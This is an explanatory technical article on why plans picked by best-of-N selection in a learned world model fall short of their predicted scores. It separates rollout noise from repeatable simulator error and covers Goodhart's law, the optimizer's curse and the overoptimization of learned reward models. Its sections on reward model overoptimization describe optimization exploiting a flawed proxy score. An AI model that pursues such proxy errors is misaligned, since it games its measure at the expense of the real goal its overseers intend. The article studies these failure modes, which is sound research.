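# Random noise versus systematic simulator failure on unusual candidate plans

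## How an agent chooses a plan from imagined outcomes

A world model, or simulator, is a learned model that predicts what would happen if an agent carried out a given plan. Robots and software agents use world models to compare plans without trying them. The agent draws up several candidate plans, runs each one in the simulator, scores the imagined outcomes, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The chosen plan tends to turn out worse than its score suggests. One possible reason is that the simulator overestimated that plan by chance. Another is that the plan is of an unusual kind, rare in the simulator's training data, that the simulator overestimates every time.

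In more detail, the agent first samples N candidate plans from a proposal distribution. This could be a language model asked for plausible next clicks, a robot's control policy, or a random-number generator over arm movements. The simulator then produces a rollout of each candidate, that is, one imagined run from the present situation to some horizon. A scorer turns the imagined outcome into a number, the predicted score. Finally the agent takes the candidate with the highest predicted score,

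a* = argmax over a₁, …, a_N of predicted score(a),

and executes it. This is best-of-N selection. Many systems execute only the first action of the winning plan, observe what really happened, and start again from there, a scheme engineers call model predictive control. Replanning repairs some bad predictions along the way, though not when the first action is one that nobody can undo.

### A web page and a robot's push

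Language models can simulate an agent's environment when that environment consists of text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines a text world model as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state, such as a web page, a terminal's output or a user's reply.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a web-browsing agent of this kind. In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. For each candidate, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, briefly describes how the page would change, then imagines a follow-up action and its result. GPT-4o then grades the imagined sequence as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent repeats the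 imagining and grading several times per candidate and averages the grades. "Electronics" has the highest average, 0.8 (which grades of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 would give), so the agent clicks it.

Imagining outcomes first is useful because many actions on real websites, such as submitting an order, are irreversible. It also raised the success rate on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, where Gu and colleagues measured 17.6% for an agent that acts without simulating and 23.6% for WebDreamer. But the gain depends on the simulator. When they used a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, without further training, the success rate was 17.2%, no better than without simulation.

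Some of the gain in systems like this comes from having several options to choose from, even without simulating their outcomes. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) separates this gain from the effect of simulation on WebArena-Lite, another set of web tasks. GPT-4o completed 13.94% of the tasks when it proposed only one action at each step. It completed 21.82% when it proposed five actions and ranked them without simulation, and 28.48% when a trained world model added a description of the page each action would lead to.

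The loop is the same with a video model. *DriftWorld* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. At each step, a control policy proposed 50 short sequences of movements. The video model generated the frames that should follow each sequence, a separate network scored those frames, and the robot carried out the sequence with the top score. This raised the final overlap between block and target, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.635 to 0.772. A second video model with the same architecture but a plain squared-error training objective raised the overlap only to 0.639 with the same policy and scoring network.

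Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, trained a video model on 50,000 recorded pushes by ten robot arms. A user marked a point on an object and a place where it should go, and the planner scored each push by the probability, under the model, that the point would end up there. The planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which refines its candidates over several rounds instead of picking the best of one fixed pool. It sampled 40 action sequences, kept the 10 with the highest scores, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to those, and sampled 40 more from it. It went through four such rounds before the first move. Later candidates in CEM therefore come from wherever the simulator's scores are high.

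### What a predicted score contains

In all of these systems the agent acts on predicted scores alone. The executed value, which is the value a plan has when the agent carries it out in the real environment or a trusted engine, becomes known only afterwards, and only for the plan that won. Predicted score minus executed value is the overestimate. It has three parts:

predicted score = executed value + rollout noise + model-specific error + shared error

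To make the parts exact, let S(a) be the score of plan a in one rollout of one simulator, and V(a) its executed value (the average value, if the environment itself is random). Now imagine training a great many simulators on the same data with the same design, differing only in accidents such as their random starting weights, and running plan a many times in each. Write S₁(a) for the average over rollouts of the simulator the agent actually has, and S₂(a) for the average over all the simulators. Then

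S(a) = V(a) + [S(a) − S₁(a)] + [S₁(a) − S₂(a)] + [S₂(a) − V(a)].

The bracketed terms are, in order, rollout noise, model-specific error and shared error, and the equation holds by construction. In an invented example, a plan worth 0.3 scores 1.0 in one rollout. The agent's simulator gives it 0.8 on average, and the whole family of simulators gives it 0.7 on average. The rollout overestimates the plan by 0.7, of which 0.2 is rollout noise, 0.1 is model-specific error and 0.4 is shared error.

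| Part of the error | What redraws it | Which average shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout noise | Running the plan again | Over rollouts |
| Model-specific error | Training another simulator on the same data | Over simulators |
| Shared error | Nothing, while data and design stay the same | None |

If the agent averages R independent rollouts in each of K independently trained simulators, the variance due to rollout noise falls by a factor of KR and the variance due to model-specific error falls by a factor of K, while the shared error does not change. An agent with one simulator can only increase R, so its model-specific and shared errors act as a single fixed bias. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026), a study of video world models for planning, likewise states that more rollouts per candidate reduce the variance of the candidate's estimated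 utility but not the bias.

A language model that always picks its most probable next word gives the same rollout every time, so it has no rollout noise and all of its error is repeatable. If one fixed network or one prompted language model scores the outcomes from every simulator, its consistent mistakes are part of the shared error, and training more simulators does not reduce them.

### Repeatable errors and unfamiliar plans

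A simulator's error may be redrawn or may repeat when the simulator is run again on the same plan. This is separate from whether the plan is ordinary or strange, which depends on what the simulator's training data contained, so either kind of error can occur with either kind of plan.

Support is how well the training data covers a given situation and plan. Kim and colleagues measure it by dividing the probability that the planner takes action a in scene x by the probability that the person or system that collected the training data took that action in that scene. A ratio of 20 means the planner takes the action 20 times as often as the data collector did, and an action that never appears in the data has no finite ratio. Support is a matter of degree and depends on both the situation and the plan, so a common kick can have little support in an uncommon crosswind. In their experiments, they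 varied support directly by letting 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the training clips depart from a default action. A general-purpose language model used as a simulator has no such data collector to supply the denominator, so calling a plan unusual becomes more of a judgement.

Familiar plans can carry repeatable errors, and the training objective is a common source of them. Lu and colleagues added a special term to their objective to keep the video model from ignoring the robot's action and predicting that little would change. A simulator with that habit would be wrong about the most ordinary pushes in its own training set, and wrong again on every rerun. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* has a similar case in text. One simulator learned to reproduce the full structure of the next page. On held-out examples from the same collection, another language model then read its predictions and tried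 to pick the true next page out of two. It was right 47.77% of the time, about what a coin would manage. A simulator trained on the same data to make its descriptions distinguish between the outcomes of different actions reached 80.80%. Coverage was equal, so coverage cannot explain the difference. (The accuracy figure does not itself show how much of the error would recur on a rerun, but a prediction that mostly copies the unchanged part of a page is hardly a matter of luck.)

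Simulators can also get unfamiliar plans right. Finn and Levine tested their robot mainly on objects absent from the training set, and it still moved the marked points from an average of 5.10 pixels from their goals to 2.52, compared with 3.19 for the best of three simpler methods. Design can help. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a robot world model that receives the planned motion as drawn images of the arm's skeleton instead of a list of numbers, so that what it learned about how objects respond carries over to motions it never saw in training. Gaps in the training data also matter less in some tasks. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, an arm reaches for a point with nothing in the way, so outcomes vary smoothly with the action. Filling the gaps lowered the planner's losses at low support in every task except this one, where there was no problem to fix.

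Low support is a reason to suspect a prediction, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong. A failure on an unfamiliar case also does not show which part of the error caused it. Finn and Levine report that a plan to rotate a bottle failed because the model had the wrong mass for it. The bottle was empty and slid along with the arm instead of turning. If a camera image does not show whether a bottle is full, the mistake would probably recur across repeated rollouts, but they do not report testing this.

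### Regressional and extremal selection

Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score also selects among the errors in those scores, whatever kind they are. The names for this effect come from work on Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In a December 2017 post, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more fully. Two of the four require only selection on an imperfect measure.

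The simpler kind is regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure M as the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A case with a large M probably has both a large G and a large noise term, so among cases selected for high M, G falls predictably short of M. For a planner choosing among candidates, M is a plan's predicted score and G is its value when executed, so selection favours candidates whose random error happened to be upward. Decision analysts had described this effect earlier. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option can be expected to disappoint even when every estimate is unbiased, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat "optimizer's curse" as the more common name for the same effect. The size of the disappointment depends on the noise and the number of candidates.

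Extremal selection favours candidates from a region where the usual link between predicted score and executed value breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the measure relies on an approximate relationship learned from ordinary cases, where the terms it leaves out are small. Selection then moves toward cases where those terms are large. In the second, the relationship changes past some boundary. In their example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so a formula linking measured wind to damage can be correct below that point and wrong above it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between the regressional and extremal problems to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They also note that the extremal problem may not appear at all under weak optimization.

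The remaining two mechanisms are causal, where intervening on the measure breaks its connection to the goal, and adversarial, where another agent exploits the measure. They matter less for a planner picking from a list. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the four categories to selecting text by a learned score. It predicts that the causal kind would look much like the regressional kind in its experiments, and describes its models as too weak for the adversarial kind.

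These categories do not correspond neatly to the three parts of the error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the measure is a fixed function of the case, so measuring the same case twice gives the same number, noise included. Selection is regressional when the error varies across candidates without any pattern. Rollout noise varies this way, and so does model-specific error when it is slightly high on one familiar plan and slightly low on the next. In the second case, extra rollouts leave the regressional effect in place, but extra simulators reduce it. Extremal selection requires errors that are concentrated in particular regions. The most likely source is shared error on plans with little support, although a single simulator can also have a bad region that the others lack.

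Suppose an agent picks the best of fifty plans, with a predicted score of 0.9, and the plan turns out to be worth 0.4. In a similar case from Kim and colleagues, the imagined video is sharp and shows the tip of a robot arm reaching its target, but the real arm fails to get there, and nothing in the video indicates the failure. The overestimate of 0.5 that the agent selected could come from a lucky rollout, a quirk of this one simulator, or a mistake that every simulator built from the same data would make.

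## How selection turns random noise into overestimates

A lucky rollout is the easiest of these causes to analyse, because probability theory gives the size of its effect. Suppose for now that the simulator has no repeatable errors, so its average over many rollouts is exactly right for every plan. A single rollout then gives an unbiased estimate of a plan's value, and the winner's score is too high on average only because of regressional selection.

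Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, all worth exactly zero, and estimates with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one then often has the highest estimate. It is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Their 2006 article gave the last two as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so the disappointment shrinks considerably more slowly than readers of the original would think.

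The effect does not depend on the shape of the noise. *SAFER* (2026), a study of world-model planning for self-driving cars, states that a model that is unbiased at every candidate overestimates the one it selects, on average, by at least the expected regret, which is the average value the agent loses by missing the truly best plan. This follows because the winner's score is at least as high as the best plan's score, which is right on average. The winner's score therefore averages at least the best plan's true value, while the winner's own true value is lower, on average, by the expected regret.

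### The normal case

Exact sizes require a specific model. Let the executed values V of the N plans be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_V. Let the noise E in each score be an independent normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ_E. The predicted score is S = V + E, so scores are also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation

σ_S = √(σ_V² + σ_E²).

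The expected top score among N plans is μ + σ_S m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

m_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a draw below z. The integrand covers the case where one plan draws z and the other N − 1 draw lower values, and the factor N is there because any of the plans could be the highest. m_N is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly, roughly like the square root of log N.

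How much of a high score is real value depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between plans:

λ = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²).

Consider the remainder V − λS. The covariance of V with S is σ_V², and λ times the variance of S is also σ_V², so the remainder has zero covariance with S. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. A plan's score therefore carries no information about the remainder, which always averages (1 − λ)μ, and it follows that

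E[V | S = s] = μ + λ(s − μ).

The agent chooses by looking at scores and nothing else, so this holds for the winner as well as for a plan picked at random. Putting in the expected top score gives

expected value of the winner = μ + λ σ_S m_N

expected overestimate = (1 − λ) σ_S m_N.

The winner's lead over an average plan divides into value and noise in proportion to their variances. In *Decision System Engineering*, a study of errors made by panels and pipelines of fallible judges, Arbuzov (2026) equivalently writes the overestimate as σ_E √(1 − λ) m_N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves the formula for the conditional mean and shows that it holds approximately for small, bounded noise of any shape when the values are normal.

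### A worked example

In the table, μ = 0 and both standard deviations are 1, so λ is one half. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured. The columns for 16 rollouts are for an agent that runs each plan 16 times and averages the scores.

| Plans compared | Winner's score, 1 rollout | Winner's value, 1 rollout | Winner's score, 16 rollouts | Winner's value, 16 rollouts | Winner's value, no noise |
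|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.43 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 3.14 | 3.24 |

With 100 plans and one rollout each, the winner scores 3.55 but is worth 1.77, so half of its apparent advantage is luck. It is still far better than a randomly chosen plan, which would be worth 0. In this model, the winner's true value keeps rising as the agent considers more plans, but so does the overestimate, from 1.09 with 10 plans to 2.29 with 1,000. A growing gap between prediction and outcome therefore does not prove that the extra search is doing harm.

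### Averaging over rollouts

If the agent averages R independent rollouts per plan, the noise variance falls from σ_E² to σ_E²/R and the reliability λ rises. In the example, 16 rollouts raise λ from 0.5 to 0.94. The winner of 100 now scores almost one point less, but its true value is 2.43, close to the 2.51 that noiseless scores would give. The overestimate drops from 1.77 to 0.15.

That is nearly a twelvefold reduction for sixteen times as much computation. The reduction depends on how much the plans differ in quality. If they are all equally good, the overestimate shrinks only by a factor of the square root of R. Arbuzov works out this case for bidders who each average several estimates before an auction. If the plans differ widely compared with the noise, the overestimate shrinks by a factor of almost R.

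Rollouts take computation, so an agent has to choose between trying more plans and running more rollouts per plan. If it can run 1,600 rollouts in the example, trying 1,600 plans once each yields a winner worth about 2.39, and trying 100 plans 16 times each yields one worth about 2.43. Trying 400 plans four times each does better, at about 2.65. When the noise is larger, the best split has fewer plans and more rollouts per plan.

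Results from a different kind of selection loop suggest that the model gets the size of the effect about right. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions, four rewrites at a time. The loop kept the best-scoring rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang compared the kept rewrite's measured gain with its gain on 600 questions held back from the loop. More test questions reduce the noise in a rewrite's score, much as more rollouts do for a plan. Among rewrites kept in the first round, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. A normal model, with its prior taken from a separate pilot, gave 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3.

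The model's predictions match the overstatement only on average. In one setting with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points, while the model predicted 7.0. In another, it was 1.9 points, while the model predicted 5.9. Each of these comparisons is based on only a handful of rewrites.

Their loop, like many agents, acts only if the best candidate seems to beat the status quo. This second filter selects for upward errors even when there is just one candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of a single change that does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise. Its score is unbiased, but when the score is high enough to pass, it is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average.

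### Shrinking the scores

The agent can also leave the noise alone and correct for it. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment. The decision maker states a prior distribution for the true values and a model of how accurate the estimates are, computes the expected true value of each option given the estimates, and then chooses the option for which that is highest. In the normal case this means replacing each score by

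μ + λ(S − μ),

which pulls it toward the prior mean. In the worked example the adjustment halves every score. The winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is what the plan is worth on average, so the expected disappointment is gone.

Halving all the scores leaves them in the same order, so the agent still executes the same plan. But it gains an unbiased forecast, which matters when it must decide whether the best plan is worth the resources it requires or whether to act at all. In Hu and Tang's test on 16 questions, shrinking the winners' measured advantages brought their average within 0.6 points of the held-out average, compared with an error of 5.0 points without shrinkage. However, they also found that an acceptance rule based on the same Bayesian calculation did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher.

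The adjustment depends on the accuracy of the prior and the noise estimate. If the agent in the example believed λ to be 0.8 when it is really 0.5, it would shrink 3.55 to 2.84 and still overestimate the winner by more than 1. An agent can estimate λ from its own rollouts. It measures the noise from the spread between repeated runs of one plan, then treats the remaining spread between plans as real differences in value. This method assumes that the simulator has no repeatable errors. If the simulator scores a plan 0.4 too high on every run, the agent counts that 0.4 as value and shrinks the plan's score too little.

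### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that noise is equally large for every plan, is independent of the plan's value and of the noise in other scores, and very rarely produces extreme errors. *SAFER* shows that the winning plan's score exceeds its true value on average under much weaker conditions. The reassuring results, that more candidates always help and that shrinking the scores doesn't change their order, depend more on these assumptions.

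When noise is unequal, taking the top score favours the plans with the noisiest scores. Arbuzov simulated ten bidders for one item whose estimates differed only in precision, with noise ranging from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder won 0.85% of the contests and the noisiest won 20.5%. Shrinkage now improves the choice. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Plan A scores 3.0 with a noise standard deviation of 2, and plan B scores 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The adjusted scores are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the agent should take B. If rollouts vary most on unusual plans, taking the top score will favour those plans.

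Different kinds of dependence between scores have different effects. An error that raises every plan's score equally, such as one caused by starting all the rollouts from the same misread camera image, makes the winner look better than it is but cannot change which plan wins. Correlation between the rollouts of a single plan is more harmful. If their errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ_E², however many rollouts the agent runs. The part that remains is the repeatable error described in the previous section. Plans can also resemble each other. In CEM, later candidates cluster around earlier winners, so a hundred of them vary less than a hundred independent draws, and m_100 overstates what selection can achieve.

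If the noise depends on the true value, search can lose much or all of its benefit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of imperfect reward functions for language models. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The estimate is unbiased at every level of value, and none of the error distributions has unusual extremes. Only about one option in a billion is worth more than 6, but about one in a thousand is worth between −1 and 1 and scores above 6 because of error. Options that score above 6 are therefore worth only about 0.4 on average, compared with about 0.9 for options that score exactly 2. As the required score rises further, the average value of the options that reach it approaches 1 but never exceeds it. Selection can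 even do worse than random choice if the noise is largest for the worst options, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove for sampled answers in *Whether or Where?*.

Heavy tails have a similar effect even when the errors are independent of value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so one error among thousands of draws can exceed every real difference between plans. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error has a heavy tail and the value a sufficiently lighter one, the average value of options scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the independent error is instead sufficiently light-tailed and value has no upper limit, that average rises without limit. When value has an upper limit, Gui and colleagues find that the average value of the selected options keeps rising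 toward that limit with normal errors, levels off below it with Laplace errors (whose tails are exactly exponential), and eventually falls back to the overall average with heavy-tailed errors. A light tail doesn't guarantee improvement when the error isn't independent of value. In one case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), where the error depends on the goal, a lighter tail makes the value collapse sooner.

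Many planners avoid extreme errors because their scorers can only return numbers in a fixed range, such as the grades of 0, 0.5 and 1 in WebDreamer. But with such scores, many plans can tie at the maximum. Suppose each plan has its own chance of success, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each simulated rollout succeeds with exactly that probability. With one rollout each, about 50 of 100 plans succeed and tie for first place. A plan picked from this group really succeeds two times in three, and considering another thousand plans would only enlarge the tie. With 16 rollouts each, about six plans succeed in all 16, and a plan picked from these really succeeds 94% of the time. In this setting, extra rollouts remain useful long after extra candidates have stopped helping.

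### A peak that normal noise cannot produce

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by three OpenAI researchers, reported a pattern that does not fit the normal model. The experiments used GPT-3-series models and reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. The researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores and used smaller reward models, trained on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, as imperfect measures of them. They then selected answers by the small model's score. As they selected harder, the true score first rose and then fell, both when they picked the best of n samples and when they trained the language model to seek a high score.

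They described the best-of-n curve by

R = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where R is the gain in true score and d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from unselected ones. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. They settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Normal noise can explain only the α term. In the normal model, the winner's value grows with m_N, which is roughly proportional to d for large n, so the predicted curve is close to a straight line. More noise makes the slope smaller, but the curve never turns down. The OpenAI researchers drew this conclusion, and Arbuzov also argues that the maximum of normal scores reproduces the regressional part of their result but cannot produce the fall.

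At least one of the assumptions must therefore have failed. The errors may have been heavy-tailed, or error and value may have been dependent. Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence, because they examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, though they allow that OpenAI's models may have differed from the ones they tested. Not every learned reward produces a fall. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question, and the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. However, a fall that begins at n = 1,000 would not show up in a pool of 32.

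The OpenAI researchers' own explanation was extremal selection. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in its training data, where extra words no longer help. This kind of error is repeatable, so averaging would not reduce it.

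## How selection finds plans the simulator gets wrong

Adding one repeatable error to the worked example changes the result. Ordinary plans still have true values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator is right about each of them on average. But one candidate in a hundred is now an odd plan that the simulator rates at 4 when its true value is −1. Suppose first that the agent runs enough rollouts to remove the noise.

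A pool of N candidates contains no odd plan with probability 0.99^N. The winner is then the best of N ordinary plans, worth m_N on average. If the pool does contain an odd plan, that plan almost always wins, because only about one ordinary plan in 32,000 is worth more than 4. Therefore

expected value of the winner ≈ 0.99^N × m_N − (1 − 0.99^N).

For N = 100 this is 0.366 × 2.51 − 0.634 = 0.28. The table gives 0.29 because it also includes the rare ordinary plans worth more than 4. The example is invented, and the table is calculated from its assumptions.

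| Plans compared | Chance that an odd plan wins | Winner's score | Winner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 17 | 16% | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.45 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 4.01 | −0.84 |

As candidates are added, the winner's score keeps rising, but its value peaks at 16 or 17 candidates and then falls. An eighteenth candidate improves the best ordinary plan by only 0.026 on average. It also has a 1% chance of being odd and replacing a plan worth about 1.8 with one worth −1. That risk lowers the expected value by 0.028, slightly more than the gain. Each further candidate brings a smaller improvement, while its chance of being odd stays at 1%. If only one plan in a thousand were odd, the value would peak near N = 100, at about 2.2.

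In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found a similar rise and fall when a small Llama model answered grade-school mathematics problems and a reward model chose the best of N answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute the drop to atypical answers that lie outside the reward model's training data. In support of this, accuracy on the mathematics problems at N = 512 was 81.1% when they subtracted a penalty for answers unlike the language model's usual ones.

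### When averaging makes the choice worse

In the example, rollout noise partly protects the agent from choosing the odd plan. The pool has 99 ordinary plans and one odd plan, and each rollout has noise with standard deviation 1. With one rollout per plan, the best-scoring ordinary plan averages 3.54, partly through luck. The odd plan's noisy score averages 4, and the agent picks it about 66% of the time. If the agent runs enough rollouts to average the noise away, the best ordinary score drops to about 2.50 while the odd plan still scores 4, so the agent picks the odd plan 99.7% of the time. The expected value of the executed plan falls from roughly 0 to −0.98.

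Extra rollouts make every score more precise, but the odd plan keeps its advantage because that advantage comes from a systematic error in the simulator. Other plans no longer get the lucky scores that sometimes beat it. An agent that judged its scores only by the spread between rollouts would therefore become more confident in the wrong plan.

Averaging still helps when the pool probably contains no unusual plan. With 10 candidates drawn from the same mixture, removing the noise raises the selected plan's expected value from about 0.91 to 1.30. Whether more rollouts help therefore depends on how many candidates the agent compares and how common the badly predicted ones are.

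### Errors that are wide but not biased

A simulator can also be unreliable on odd plans without overrating or underrating them on average. Suppose the true values of odd plans have the same mean and spread as those of ordinary plans. Suppose also that the simulator's repeatable errors on odd plans have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, and that it still makes no such errors on ordinary plans.

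Selection favours the odd plans here too. In a pool of 99 ordinary plans and one odd plan, the odd plan is selected about 22% of the time. When it is, its score averages 4.2 but its true value averages 0.4, while the best ordinary plan in the same pool is worth about 2.4.

Shrinkage fixes this if the agent knows both spreads and uses a separate reliability λ for each kind of plan, as Smith and Winkler allow. λ is 1 for ordinary plans and 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 for odd ones. The odd plan's score of 4.2 shrinks to 0.42, and the plan would need an original score of around 25 to win. The average value of the executed plan rises from 2.07 to 2.50. Demski and Garrabrant give a more extreme example, in which values have variance 1 and every error is either +10 or −10. A Bayesian agent can nearly always infer from the score which error occurred, so its estimate removes almost all of the noise.

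The agent rarely knows how widely the simulator's errors vary on odd plans. Measuring this requires somebody to execute odd plans and compare the results with the predictions, and the training data by definition contains few such cases. A test set held out from the same recordings also contains few. The spread between rollouts doesn't reveal repeatable errors either.

Measuring the average error over all plans also fails. In the example, the error variance over the whole mixture is only 0.09. An agent that applied this figure to every plan would shrink all scores by about 8%, so the odd plan would win as often as before. Records of past decisions are also misleading, because they contain an odd plan mainly when the simulator scored it highly.

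Even a rough guess at the size of the errors on odd plans is much better than none. If the agent assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the truth is 3, the odd plan wins about 6% of the time instead of 22%. But the agent has to recognise which plans are odd. Demski and Garrabrant raise the deeper difficulty that a Bayesian correction relies on a prior, and the search may have optimized the plans to score well under that same prior.

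More search can also do harm in this case. If one candidate in a hundred is odd and the agent doesn't adjust its scores, the winner's expected value peaks at about 2.1 near 100 candidates, falls to about 1.2 at 1,000, and reaches its lowest point of about 0.7 at around 3,000. It then rises slowly, because a tenth of an odd plan's score is real value. Unlike in the first example, the winner never becomes worse than an average plan.

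Errors with very long tails remove even that slow recovery. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows this in a simulation of 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 plus a luck term. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck stayed fixed for a firm's lifetime and came from a very long-tailed distribution, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back toward the initial 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When each firm drew new luck every period from the same distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising, because each period was an independent test, much like a new rollout of a plan whose error is pure noise.

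### Where the sign of the error comes from

Unusual plans that score highest in a simulator tend to do worse than predicted. Selection alone can produce this shortfall, so it does not show that simulators generally overrate unusual plans.

Suppose the simulator now overrates half of the odd plans, which are worth −1, by 5 and underrates the other half by 5. Its average error on odd plans is zero, but the underrated ones score −6 and are never chosen, so the only odd plans the agent executes are overrated. The harm appears at a larger pool size than in the first example. At N = 100, the chosen plan is worth about 1.1 instead of 0.29. At N = 1,000, it is worth −0.8, as before, because a pool of that size nearly always contains an overrated plan.

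Even when the simulator strongly underrates odd plans on average, it can overrate the ones that the agent executes. If we lower the simulator's score for every odd plan by 3 in the example with wide errors, the errors average −3 with a standard deviation of 3. A single odd plan among 99 ordinary ones still wins about 4% of the time, four times its share of the pool. When it wins, the simulator has overrated it by about 3.

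Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, prove a general version of this for planners that minimize a predicted cost. They assume a fixed set of N candidates and errors that have mean zero, have no heavy tails and are independent of the real costs. On average, the chosen plan's predicted cost is then no higher than its real cost, and its real cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2σ√(2 log N), where σ is the scale of the part of the error that varies across candidates. If the errors are large compared with the real differences in cost, the plan with the lowest predicted cost among many candidates is usually the one whose cost is most underestimated.

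But selection can only find overrated plans if the simulator overrates some. If it underrates every odd plan by roughly the same large amount, odd plans never win. The agent then misses any good odd plans, and nobody notices because it doesn't execute them. So it matters whether the simulator overrates or underrates odd plans on average, because this affects how many candidates the agent can compare before it finds an overrated one. However, an agent that executes only its top choices can't learn the average error from how far those plans fall short of its predictions.

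### How far best-of-N can reach

An agent that picks from a list of sampled plans can only choose a kind of plan it has drawn at least once. If a kind of plan has probability p under the proposal distribution, the probability that it appears among N candidates is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. With 1,000 candidates, a kind of plan that turns up once in a million draws is chosen at most 0.1% of the time, however highly the simulator rates it.

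The same limit holds for each individual plan. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given answer y when no two answers have the same score. It is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between F and F⁻ is the probability of drawing y itself. For two numbers a ≥ b between 0 and 1, a^N − b^N is at most N(a − b), so selection makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) on a wider family of distances between distributions give the same factor of N in the limit.

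Researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over selected answers, the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence for best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers give as its exact value. This bound is 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely and one better than the other, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. The bound is nearly exact when the agent is unlikely to draw the same answer twice.

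With N candidates, the winner's expected overestimate is at most N times the average upward error among the proposals. In the first example, one plan in a hundred is overrated by 5, so the average upward error is 0.05. For 10 candidates the bound is 0.5 and the actual expected overestimate is 0.48. For 100 candidates they are 5 and 3.2. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar bound for an agent that picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution. If the average error under that distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f.

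### Searches that make new candidates

These limits do not hold for planners that update their proposal distribution during the search. Later rounds of CEM can reach plans that the original distribution would almost never have produced.

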